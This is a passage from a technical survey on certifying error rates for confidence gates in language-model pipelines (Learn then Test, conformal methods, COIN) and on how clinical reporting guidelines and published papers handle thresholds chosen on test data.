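For a 5% target and 95% confidence, this is 59 for one threshold, 117 for 20 and 162 for 200.

The other repair is to test thresholds in a fixed order and stop at the first failure. Each test can use the full δ because the team can certify a bad threshold, one whose true error rate exceeds the target, only if the first bad threshold in the order passes. The chance of that is at most δ.

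The team must choose the order without looking at the calibration labels. Going from strictest to loosest is natural, but the team should start with a threshold that it expects to keep enough answers. A very strict threshold may keep too few to pass even if none are wrong, and the procedure would then stop immediately. The team can also start at several points in the order and divide δ among them.

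### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, turned these ideas into a general procedure. For a confidence gate, it works as follows:

1. The team fixes the model, the confidence score, the candidate thresholds, the target α and the failure chance δ.
2. For each threshold, it sets up the hypothesis that the true error rate among kept answers exceeds α.
3. It calculates a p-value for each hypothesis on the calibration set.
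4. It applies the Bonferroni correction, fixed-order testing or another method that limits the chance of any false certification to δ.
5. It uses any threshold that passes, usually the one that keeps the most answers.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold that passes has a true error rate of at most α, so the team can use the same calibration data to choose among them without weakening the guarantee.

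Suppose we use the 200 clinical questions as a calibration set, with a target of 20% and δ = 0.05. There are six candidates, including no gate, so the Bonferroni limit is 0.05 / 6 = 0.0083.

| Threshold | Kept | Wrong | p-value | Bonferroni | Fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 60 | 4 | 0.004 | pass | pass |
| 0.80 | 100 | 10 | 0.006 | pass | pass |
| 0.70 | 130 | 16 | 0.015 | fail | pass |
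| 0.60 | 160 | 26 | 0.14 | fail | fail, stop |
| 0.50 | 180 | 36 | 0.54 | fail | not tested |
| No gate | 200 | 50 | 0.97 | fail | not tested |

With the Bonferroni correction, the team would use a threshold of 0.80 and keep 100 answers. Fixed-order testing allows 0.70, which keeps 130. The measured error rate at 0.60 is 16%, below the target, but the evidence is too weak to certify that threshold.

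A uniform bound, which covers every threshold at once, would also give a valid guarantee. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality is one example. Angelopoulos and colleagues found this approach too loose to be useful. In a simulation with 5,000 cases and three targets, fixed-order testing certified a threshold for two targets, the Bonferroni correction for one, and the uniform bound for none.

### Guarantees that hold on average

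Learn then Test limits how often calibration produces a bad threshold. Conformal risk control instead limits the average loss across both calibration sets and new cases. An average loss of 10% could mean 5% after half of all calibrations and 15% after the other half, so this guarantee is less informative for a team that calibrates only once.

The original method requires a loss that never increases as the threshold rises. One such loss is 1 if the gate keeps a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. For losses between 0 and 1, the rule picks the lowest threshold at which

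(total calibration loss + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of calibration cases. The extra 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the new case. With a 10% target, the clinical example gives 17/201 = 8.5% at a threshold of 0.70 and 27/201 = 13.4% at 0.60, so the rule picks 0.70. But this loss counts kept wrong answers as a share of all questions. As a share of kept answers, the measured error rate at 0.70 is 12.3%.

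The method is harder to apply to the error rate among kept answers, because raising the threshold can remove correct answers and make that rate worse. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, shows that the guarantee, which holds on average, then depends on how much the chosen threshold changes when one calibration case is left out. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) gives a guarantee that holds only approximately in finite samples.

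Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2026) proposed a rule for this error rate in *LEC*. It uses the loosest threshold at which the number of wrong kept answers plus one is at most α times the number kept, where α is the target error rate. In the clinical example with a 20% target, the rule allows a threshold of 0.60. That threshold keeps 160 answers, of which 26 are wrong, and 27 is less than 32 (20% of 160). Wang and colleagues claim that the average error rate stays within the target whenever calibration and test cases are exchangeable.

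A later paper, *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, disproves this with an exact counterexample. When answers are ranked from most to least confident, the first 10% are right, the next 10% wrong, the next 40% right and the last 40% wrong. With 25 calibration cases and a 20% target, the rule's average error rate is 20.8%. The excess is small and the pattern is artificial, but the claim was supposed to hold for every pattern.

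The paper's own method first certifies a safe threshold on separate data, then relaxes it by a limited amount. The method still kept fewer answers than Learn then Test in 51 of 60 comparisons, although the two provide different guarantees.

### Controlling false discoveries

A wrong answer that passes the gate is a false discovery. The false discovery rate is the average share of wrong answers among those kept from a batch, with the share counted as zero if the gate keeps none. The marginal false discovery rate is the expected number of wrong kept answers divided by the expected number kept. With one answer per question and a fixed threshold, the marginal rate equals the error rate among kept answers, as *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) points out.

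Conformal alignment controls the false discovery rate at a target level α by choosing a cut-off for each new batch. It gives each new answer a p-value of (w + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration answers and w is how many of them were wrong but scored at least as high as the new answer. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then sorts the batch's m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most iα/m, and keeps the first i answers.

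Suppose 100 new clinical answers have the same mix of scores as the 200 calibration answers, and the target is 10%. The 30 answers with a score of 0.95 have a p-value of 5/201 = 0.025, which is below 30 × 0.1 / 100 = 0.03, so they pass. The 20 answers with a score of 0.85 have a p-value of 11/201 = 0.055, which is above the limit for including them, 50 × 0.1 / 100 = 0.05. No lower score passes either, so the gate keeps 30 answers. A batch with a different mix of scores could have a different cut-off.

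### COIN: certified thresholds for language models

*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) applies the Clopper–Pearson bound to question answering. It generates one answer per question and scores the answer's uncertainty. For each threshold, it counts the calibration answers kept and how many of those are wrong, then calculates a 95% upper bound on the error rate. It looks for the most permissive threshold whose bound meets the target.

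The 2026 conference version of *COIN* tests five language models on the multiple-choice dataset CommonsenseQA and the open-ended dataset TriviaQA, repeating each experiment 100 times with different random splits. For Qwen2.5-14B with a target error rate of 15%, the average test error rate was 14.2% on CommonsenseQA and 12.6% on TriviaQA when half the data was used for calibration, and 13.1% and 10.2% when a tenth was used. At the same target on CommonsenseQA, COIN kept 85% of the model's correct answers, 36 percentage points more than conformal alignment.

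These averages do not verify the guarantee, which limits how often the true error rate exceeds the target. The paper does allow an indirect check, because it sets the share of correct answers kept to zero in any trial whose test error rate exceeds the target. For one model, this share averaged 79% with the Clopper–Pearson bound and 92% with Hoeffding's looser bound. Since a looser bound cannot keep more answers, the Clopper–Pearson version must have exceeded its target on the test data in at least 13% of trials. This is compatible with a valid 95% guarantee because test error rates also vary by chance. When the data is split into equal halves, a threshold that only just passes would exceed the target on about 12% of splits.

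The selection rule is a more serious problem. As printed, it requires every stricter threshold to pass too, which amounts to fixed-order testing. But the strictest threshold keeps only one answer, and even if that answer is right, the upper bound on the error rate is 95%, so the rule would never certify a useful target. The implementation section instead describes taking the laxest threshold that passes, on the grounds that error rates usually rise as the gate keeps more answers. That rule needs a correction for the number of thresholds. Without one, it failed on 9.3% of calibration sets instead of 5% in the earlier example with three thresholds, even though the true error rate was the same at every threshold.

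### What the guarantees assume

Calibration and future cases must be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. The binomial test also needs independent cases, so 59 answers about ten patients do not count as 59 independent cases. The guarantee can fail when future cases differ from the calibration set. Zhou and Wang certified thresholds for a detector of AI-generated images, then tested it on images from generators missing from the calibration set. With a 20% target, the error rate never exceeded the target when the test set included at most one of the three hardest generators. It exceeded the target in 21% of runs with two of them and in every run with all three.

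Even without such a change, the guarantee applies only to the error rate over the whole population. A gate with a certified error rate of 5% could be wrong on 2% of common cases and 30% of rare ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that all the errors could fall in one group.

The labels must also be right. For open-ended questions, COIN counts an answer as right if its sentence similarity to the reference answer reaches 0.7, so the guarantee applies to that measure rather than to whether the answer is true. A single labelling mistake can matter in a small calibration set. If one of 59 answers labelled correct is in fact wrong, the upper bound on the error rate rises from just under 5% to 7.8%.

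The team must fix the model, prompt and confidence score before using the calibration labels, or count every alternative as a candidate. For the earlier search over 600 combinations of settings, the Bonferroni correction would require 184 answers with no errors to meet a 5% error target.

At 95% confidence, a gate that misses its target has at most a 5% chance of being certified, but more than 5% of certified gates may miss their targets. If 100 teams each test a gate whose true error rate is just above the target, up to five gates will pass on average, and all of those certificates will be wrong. If researchers publish only successful certifications, the literature could contain many such gates.

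### A guaranteed error rate is not a guaranteed gain

A pipeline may meet its error target without a gate. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Qwen2.5-32B was wrong on 16.0% of CommonsenseQA questions, already below the 20% target. Learn then Test gave a valid guarantee, but its gate kept 99.9% of the answers, and 16.0% of those were still wrong.

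A certified gate can do harm by discarding cases unnecessarily. In one of Zhou and Wang's simulations, 10% of all cases were errors and the target error rate was also 10%, so keeping every case would have met the target. The certified gate kept only 54.5% of cases on average, because certification requires an error rate some margin below the target.

Setting the target below the ungated error rate helps, but the ungated rate is an estimate. In the clinical example, the ungated model was wrong on 25% of questions, with a 95% lower limit of about 20%. Certifying that the gated error rate is at most 20% therefore barely shows that the gate lowers the error rate. The certified rate also doesn't reflect the 36 right answers that the gate withholds at a threshold of 0.70. The team still has to compare the gated and ungated pipelines on a test set to claim a gain.

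In a cascade, a guarantee on the answers the small model keeps does not cover the whole system. *SafeGround* (2026) uses such a guarantee to decide when a model that locates items on a screen should pass a case to a stronger model. In a CommonsenseQA cascade from the stability-compensation paper, the error rate was 8.0% on the answers the small model kept but 16.1% for the whole cascade, about the same as for the large model alone. The cascade used the large model on only 33% of questions, a real saving that the guarantee does not measure.

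### When no threshold passes

If no threshold passes, these procedures withhold every answer, so the error guarantee holds trivially but the pipeline is useless. This happened often with Zhou and Wang's detectors of faulty machine sounds, which ranked cases poorly. At targets of 20% or less, the certified rules withheld almost everything. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) addresses this by certifying the acceptance rate together with the error rate.

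A good gate can still fail to pass. With a 10% target, no threshold in the clinical example passes, even though the measured error rate at the 0.90 threshold is 6.7%. If that were the true rate, the team would need about 220 kept answers for an even chance of certifying this threshold alone. At 30% coverage, that means labelling about 730 questions.

The team could also accept a higher error rate. If it used the Bonferroni correction, it can do this without new data, because the corrected upper bounds hold for all thresholds at once, whatever the target. If it used fixed-order testing, it would need new calibration cases, because a new target changes where the testing stops. Improving the confidence score and trying again on the same cases also breaks the guarantee, unless the team counted the new score among its candidates from the start.

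## What clinical reporting guidelines ask about thresholds, and what papers do

All the remedies described so far depend on which cases the researchers used to choose their settings, and readers can usually learn that only from the paper. In medical research, reporting guidelines list what authors should disclose. Appraisal tools list questions that help readers, usually people writing systematic reviews, judge whether a study's design could have distorted its results. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* (Kachmar, Mikhlin and colleagues, 2026) warns against confusing the two, because authors can report a badly designed study thoroughly. For example, a team that reports choosing its threshold on the test set has met its duty to disclose, but its result is still too high on average.

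### What authors have to disclose

STARD, the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies, is the main checklist for papers on diagnostic tests. Under item 12a of *STARD 2015*, authors should report the "definition of and rationale for test positivity cut-offs or result categories", "distinguishing pre-specified from exploratory" ones. A confidence gate's threshold is the equivalent of such a cut-off.

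Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025) adapted the 2015 STARD list for AI in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. They consulted more than 240 people and added or revised 18 items. According to *AUDIT-AI*, a protocol for testing software that detects AI-written text, 14 of those items are new and four are revised, while the cut-off item, now numbered 15c, comes directly from the 2015 list. Its wording in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* is unchanged.

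One of the new items, 15b, is more useful here than the old one. Under it, authors describe how they developed the test, "including any training, validation, testing and external evaluation", and give the sample sizes, so a team without a calibration set would have no sample size to report for one.

TRIPOD+AI (2024) is the checklist for papers on models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome. Authors who follow it explain how they identified any classification thresholds, divided their data and tuned the model. TRIPOD-LLM (2025), the version for language models, also covers thresholds, and it adds how authors designed and selected their prompts and what data they used to develop them. Explaining how a threshold was found takes more than labelling it "exploratory", but a team could still write "we maximised the Youden index" without saying which cases it used.

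### What readers have to judge

Reviewers of diagnostic studies have relied on *QUADAS-2*, published in 2011, for more than a decade. It includes the question, "If a threshold was used, was it pre-specified?" The reviewer answers yes, no or unclear, treats a "no" as a warning, and then rates the risk of bias as low, high or unclear. The accompanying explanation, which cites the 2008 simulations by Leeflang and colleagues, is that a threshold chosen to optimise sensitivity or specificity will probably perform worse in new patients.

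Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues published a successor, QUADAS-3, in February 2026, and the University of Bristol now recommends it over the older version. The main change is that reviewers judge each accuracy estimate separately instead of judging the study as a whole. So if a paper reports one result at a prespecified threshold and another at the best threshold in its sweep, a reviewer can trust the first and mark down the second.

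None of the 34 questions for appraising prediction models in *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) mentions a classification threshold. The closest is whether the researchers avoided relying on "only apparent performance", meaning performance on the data used to develop the model. Another is about leakage between training and test sets. A question about cross-validation and the bootstrap is also directly relevant: "were all model development steps replicated in the resampling process?"

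### Applying the questions to one pipeline

Suppose a team tries several prompts, values of k, passage filters and thresholds on the same 200 clinical questions, then publishes the best combination. In the methods section, the team writes that the pipeline retrieved five passages, dropped any with a relevance score below 0.5, and withheld answers with a confidence score below 0.80. Another team could rebuild the pipeline from this description but could not tell from it that the first team had tried other settings.

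The table shows whether honest answers to each document's questions would reveal that the team chose a setting on its test set.

| Document | Threshold | Prompt | k or passage filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| STARD 2015 | Yes | No | No |
| STARD-AI | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| TRIPOD+AI | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| QUADAS-2 | Yes | No | No |
| PROBAST+AI | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps |

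The STARD cut-off item covers "test positivity" cut-offs, the scores at which a finished test counts as positive. It doesn't cover k or the filter's 0.5, which are cut-offs in the ordinary sense but only determine what the model reads. The team can therefore comply fully with the item by calling its 0.80 exploratory, and leave out the rest of the search. This gap is serious because, in the earlier calculation for 200 cases, choosing among 20 combinations of prompt and k inflated the result by 4.2 points, compared with 1.6 for a threshold sweep on a useless gate.

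PROBAST+AI, by contrast, has no question about thresholds, but its general principle covers every setting equally. According to Moons and colleagues, evaluation data should ideally be separate from the data used to train, select or tune a model. A reader who applies this to the whole pipeline will object to all four of the team's choices. But if "the model" is taken to mean only the language model, a reader may object to none of them, because another company trained it and has presumably never seen these 200 questions. The test then looks like an external validation, which is the most respected kind.

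The leakage question is also easy to misread. Moons and colleagues define leakage as development data getting into the evaluation, whereas here the team used its evaluation data for development. The effect on the result is similar, but a reader who checks only for duplicates between the training and test sets would miss the problem.

"Prespecified" also has to be defined relative to a particular dataset. If a team chooses a threshold of 0.80 on a calibration set and freezes it before testing, the threshold is data-driven but prespecified with respect to the test set, so choosing it does not inflate the test result. If the paper calls the threshold only "data-driven" or "exploratory", a strict reviewer could penalize it without good reason.

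Cross-validation causes a similar problem for QUADAS-2. Cross-validated thresholds are not prespecified, so the literal answer to the question is "no", even though the procedure removes the bias. The PROBAST+AI question about resampling handles this case correctly. It would also identify the common mistake of cross-validating the confidence score and then choosing one threshold on the whole pool.

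### What authors do

The best numbers on how papers choose thresholds come from depression screening. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 studies of screening questionnaires, with a median of 194 participants, about 20 of whom had depression. In 76% of the studies, the authors found an optimal cut-off that differed from the standard one. In 40% of those, or about 50 of the 172 studies, they recommended their own cut-off for their population.

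Recommending a different optimal cut-off is a problem because it encourages clinics to adopt one whose accuracy is probably overstated. Finding a different optimum is not itself a fault, since chance often produces one in samples of this size.

Papers on medical AI often don't report how the decision threshold was chosen. Chen, Geevarghese and colleagues (2024), in *Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Reporting in Ophthalmology*, examined 37 prospective studies of models that classify eye disease. They looked for an explanation of how the developers had set thresholds to suit the model's intended use, and 13 of the studies reported thresholds. The other 24 may still be unbiased, because several of the studies tested the same few commercial products, and a product's threshold may well have been fixed before the study began. But readers can't tell whether a threshold was fixed in advance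 or tuned on the study's data unless the paper reports it.

The ophthalmology review covers papers up to January 2022. A more recent review, *TRIAGE* (2026), still lists threshold selection among the details that papers on diagnostic AI often omit, but it doesn't count how many papers omit it.

When authors call a threshold prespecified, readers can seldom check. A dated registration or protocol would settle the question, and STARD 2015 added items for both, partly to prevent selective reporting, but few authors supply them. *Diagnostic accuracy research in glaucoma is still incompletely reported* (2017) found that 2 of 106 studies gave a registration number and 2 said where to find the protocol. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* (2022) found a registration number in 1 of 114 papers from the journal *European Radiology*. A threshold's inclusion in the methods section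 is weak evidence that it was prespecified, because authors generally write that section after they have seen the results.

A completed checklist is also weak evidence. One study that uses acoustic features comes with a completed STARD-AI checklist, in which the entry for cut-offs cites a paragraph of the methods and the entries for registration, protocol and sample size are blank. The checklist shows where the authors discuss the cut-off, but not whether they fixed it in advance. Kachmar and colleagues cite an analysis of papers that mention CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging, which found that authors often said they had followed it without providing a completed copy.

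There has been some progress. *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts* cites evaluations in which reporting became more complete in the years after STARD first appeared.

### What reviewers do with the answers

An appraisal tool helps only if reviewers act on what they find, and four reviews from 2026 handled thresholds in four different ways.

- *Diagnostic accuracy of MRI and US for identifying acute rejection*, on kidney transplants, found that most studies did not make clear whether their thresholds were prespecified. The reviewers rated eight studies "unclear" for the index test, the test under evaluation.
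- In *The Diagnostic Accuracy of Neutrophil-to-Lymphocyte Ratio (NLR) Compared to C-Reactive Protein (CRP)*, on inflammation of the gallbladder, every included study had taken its threshold from its own ROC curve. The reviewers knew this, and still rated every one of them "unclear".
- The reviewers in *Prognostic accuracy of severity grading score and severity scoring index*, on a viral haemorrhagic fever, noted that some studies had set thresholds using the patients' outcomes, and that this could inflate the results. They nevertheless described the 14 studies as consistently sound in the index test domain.
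- *Diagnostic Accuracy of VE1 Immunohistochemistry for BRAF p.V600E in Colorectal Carcinoma*, on a stain that detects a mutation in bowel cancer, used the new QUADAS-3. The reviewers rated 13 of 28 estimates at high risk of bias for the index test, and listed thresholds that were post hoc or poorly defined among their main concerns.

The gallbladder ratings are hard to defend. QUADAS-2 reserves "unclear" for studies that report too little to permit a judgment, but these studies reported that their thresholds came from the data. They received the same rating as the kidney studies, which did not report where their thresholds came from. The stricter ratings in the last review cannot confidently be attributed to QUADAS-3, because the reviewers, the test and the studies were all different.

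### Thresholds for screening abstracts

*Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* (Sciurti, Migliara and colleagues, 2025) is a good test of these questions because it reports both prespecified and optimised thresholds for a language model gate. Systematic reviewers have to screen thousands of titles and abstracts to find the few that may be relevant. Sciurti and colleagues prompted three small models to rate each record from 0 to 100 for inclusion, using the records of three published reviews for which human reviewers had already made the decisions. Records rated at or above the threshold go forward, and the rest drop out.

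They fixed thresholds of 25, 50 and 75 in advance. In a supplementary analysis, they also drew an ROC curve for each model and review and chose the threshold closest to its top-left corner, where sensitivity and specificity would both be 100%.

| | Vaccine literacy | Antibiotic resistance | Vitamins and COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records screened | 1,757 | 21,116 | 7,693 |
| Records kept by the human reviewers | 64 | 322 | 72 |
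| Optimal threshold, GPT-4o mini | 47.5 | 35.7 | 47.5 |
| Optimal threshold, Llama 3.1 8B | 65 | 97 | 55 |
| Optimal threshold, Gemma 2 9B | 75 | 55 | 35 |

(The 35.7 is probably a misprint for 37.5. The ratings are whole numbers, and ROC software normally places a threshold halfway between two of them.)

Sciurti and colleagues do not describe using separate records to choose these thresholds. They apparently chose each one using the same records and human decisions that they then used to measure its performance.

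The resulting optimism is probably small. With about 50 cases of depression, the PHQ-9 experiments overstated the Youden index by 2.2 points, or 1.1 points of balanced accuracy. These reviews have between 64 and 322 kept records. On the COVID-19 review, the three models' balanced accuracy ranged from 88.9% to 91.2% at the prespecified threshold of 50 and from 89.1% to 91.3% at the optimal thresholds, so there was hardly any gain to inflate. Some of the variation in the table is not a real difference between gates. For example, a threshold of 47.5 keeps the same records as 50 if the model never gives a rating of 48 or 49.

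Llama is the exception. On the antibiotic review, its specificity was about 12.7% at all three prespecified thresholds, because it rated most of the irrelevant records 75 or higher. Its balanced accuracy was 56.2%, compared with at least 76.7% at its optimal threshold of 97. With 322 relevant records, chance can explain only a small part of that 20-point difference, so the prespecified thresholds caused a large regret.

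Borrowing a threshold from another review would not have avoided this. Llama's best thresholds on the other two reviews were 65 and 55. Its specificity on the antibiotic review was the same at 50 as at 75, so either threshold would have let through about 87% of the irrelevant records.

Finding the threshold of 97 in advance would require labelled records from the antibiotic review itself, where relevant records are so rare that a random sample of 500 would contain only about eight. Finding the optimum the way Sciurti and colleagues did would mean screening the entire review by hand, which is the work the gate is meant to save. Sciurti and colleagues acknowledge that the optimal threshold is unknown at the start of a new review. They suggest using a threshold of 50 and combining the three models' outputs by vote. This is reasonable advice, but it also comes from comparing options on these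 three reviews.

Their abstract rightly bases its claims on the prespecified thresholds and leaves the optimised ones to the body of the paper. However, it gives the models' sensitivity as "up to 100%", which is the best result across three models, three reviews and several thresholds. That figure covers only the records that human reviewers kept after reading the full text, and the three reviews had just 18, 25 and 37 of these. A model that finds all 18 could still miss up to 15% of relevant records in the long run, at 95% confidence. The models' majority vote is better evidence, because it found all 80 such records at each of the prespecified thresholds. If the three reviews are pooled, the upper limit on the share of relevant records missed falls to 3.7%.

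Sciurti and colleagues state that they followed TRIPOD-LLM. A careful reader can work out from their paper how they chose the optimal thresholds, but the paper doesn't mention splitting the data, and the reader has to infer from that omission which data they used to choose them.

### Is disclosure enough?

Some researchers would argue that exploratory work only needs to be labeled as exploratory. A first study can show whether a score is worth pursuing, and a later study can test the threshold on new cases. STARD's cut-off item permits exploratory thresholds as long as authors identify them. A ban on threshold sweeps would also hide useful results. If Sciurti and colleagues had reported only their prespecified thresholds, readers would have concluded that Llama's ratings were nearly worthless for the antibiotic review, when the ratings were quite informative and the thresholds were in the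 wrong place. When data are plentiful, as in Burleigh's 2,100 grading decisions, the correction may be too small to matter.

Many readers see only the abstract, where a result can appear without the label that explains its threshold. Guidelines ask for little about thresholds there. *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics* (Pigg, Nagendrababu and colleagues, 2024) adapts STARD 2015 for research on root canal treatment. Its seven items for the abstract cover the study's design, the number of participants with the condition, the precision of the estimates and the funding, but not how the authors chose the cut-off. An author can follow all seven and still report the best result from a sweep of cut-offs in the abstract without identifying it as such.

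Readers also can't tell from the label "exploratory" how much to discount the result, because the label can mean a sweep over one threshold or a search over 600 combinations. Expert readers don't always discount a result even when they know they should, as the review of gallbladder studies shows.

El Emam, Klement and Malin (2023), in *Reporting and Methodological Observations on Prognostic and Diagnostic Machine Learning Studies*, summarise what peer reviewers criticised in submissions to the journal *JMIR AI*. They separate limitations that authors cannot control from those that result from authors' own decisions, and advise fixing critical weaknesses of the second kind instead of moving them to the "Limitations" section. They also say authors need to document the decision threshold and justify its value.

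In most gated pipelines, authors who chose a threshold on the test set can fix this weakness rather than only disclose it. Once they have stored the answers and scores, they can cross-validate the threshold with a few lines of code and no further model calls, which removes most of the problem. The exception is a prompt that a researcher rewrote by hand after reading the errors. In that case, a team with one small dataset may only be able to disclose the limitation.

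The two positions are compatible if authors don't present the exploratory figure as their main result. A full threshold sweep in the body of a paper does no harm and may help the next team. The gain in the abstract should come from a threshold that the team fixed beforehand or scored on cases not used to choose it. If neither figure exists, the sentence in the abstract that reports the gain should also say that the threshold was chosen on the test data.

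### A model methods paragraph

The following paragraph describes an invented cascade for clinical questions. It gives the information a reader needs to answer the questions above for every setting, not only the threshold.

> We collected 1,200 questions about the records of 400 patients. We randomly assigned 100 patients (300 questions) to a calibration set and the other 300 patients (900 questions) to a test set. On the calibration set, we compared 5 prompts, 4 values of k, retrieval with and without a relevance filter, and 10 thresholds on the small model's token probability, from 0.50 to 0.95. Of these 400 combinations, we chose the one with the highest cascade accuracy, breaking ties in favour of escalating fewer questions. It used the second prompt, k = 5, the filter and a threshold of 0.80. We registered these settings and our analysis plan before running any model on the test questions.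 We then ran the frozen cascade and the small model alone on the test set once. Our main outcome is the difference in accuracy on the same questions, with a 95% interval from resampling patients. We also report the share of questions escalated. The sweep over other thresholds on the test set is exploratory, and we did not use it to change the pipeline.

The search cannot inflate the test result, but readers can use the count of 400 combinations to judge how thoroughly the team searched and whether 300 calibration questions were enough to choose well.

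A team with only 200 questions could replace the split with cross-validation:

> We had 200 questions about 80 patients, too few to set aside a test set. We divided the patients into five folds. For each fold, we repeated the entire search over prompts, k, filter and threshold on the other four folds, and scored the chosen combination on the fold we had left out. We report accuracy on the pooled answers from all five folds. The selected threshold was 0.80 in three folds and 0.70 in two. The pipeline we release uses 0.80, which we chose on all 200 questions, and we have not tested that pipeline on new questions. We wrote the five prompts before we looked at any of these questions.

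The last sentence is easy to forget. If the team had written its prompts while reading errors on the same 200 questions, it should disclose that in the paragraph instead.

For the larger study, the abstract needs only a few extra words to show where the threshold came from:

> On 900 test questions, a cascade with all settings fixed using data from separate patients answered 83.0% correctly, compared with 79.0% for the small model alone (difference 4.0 points, 95% interval 1.8 to 6.2).
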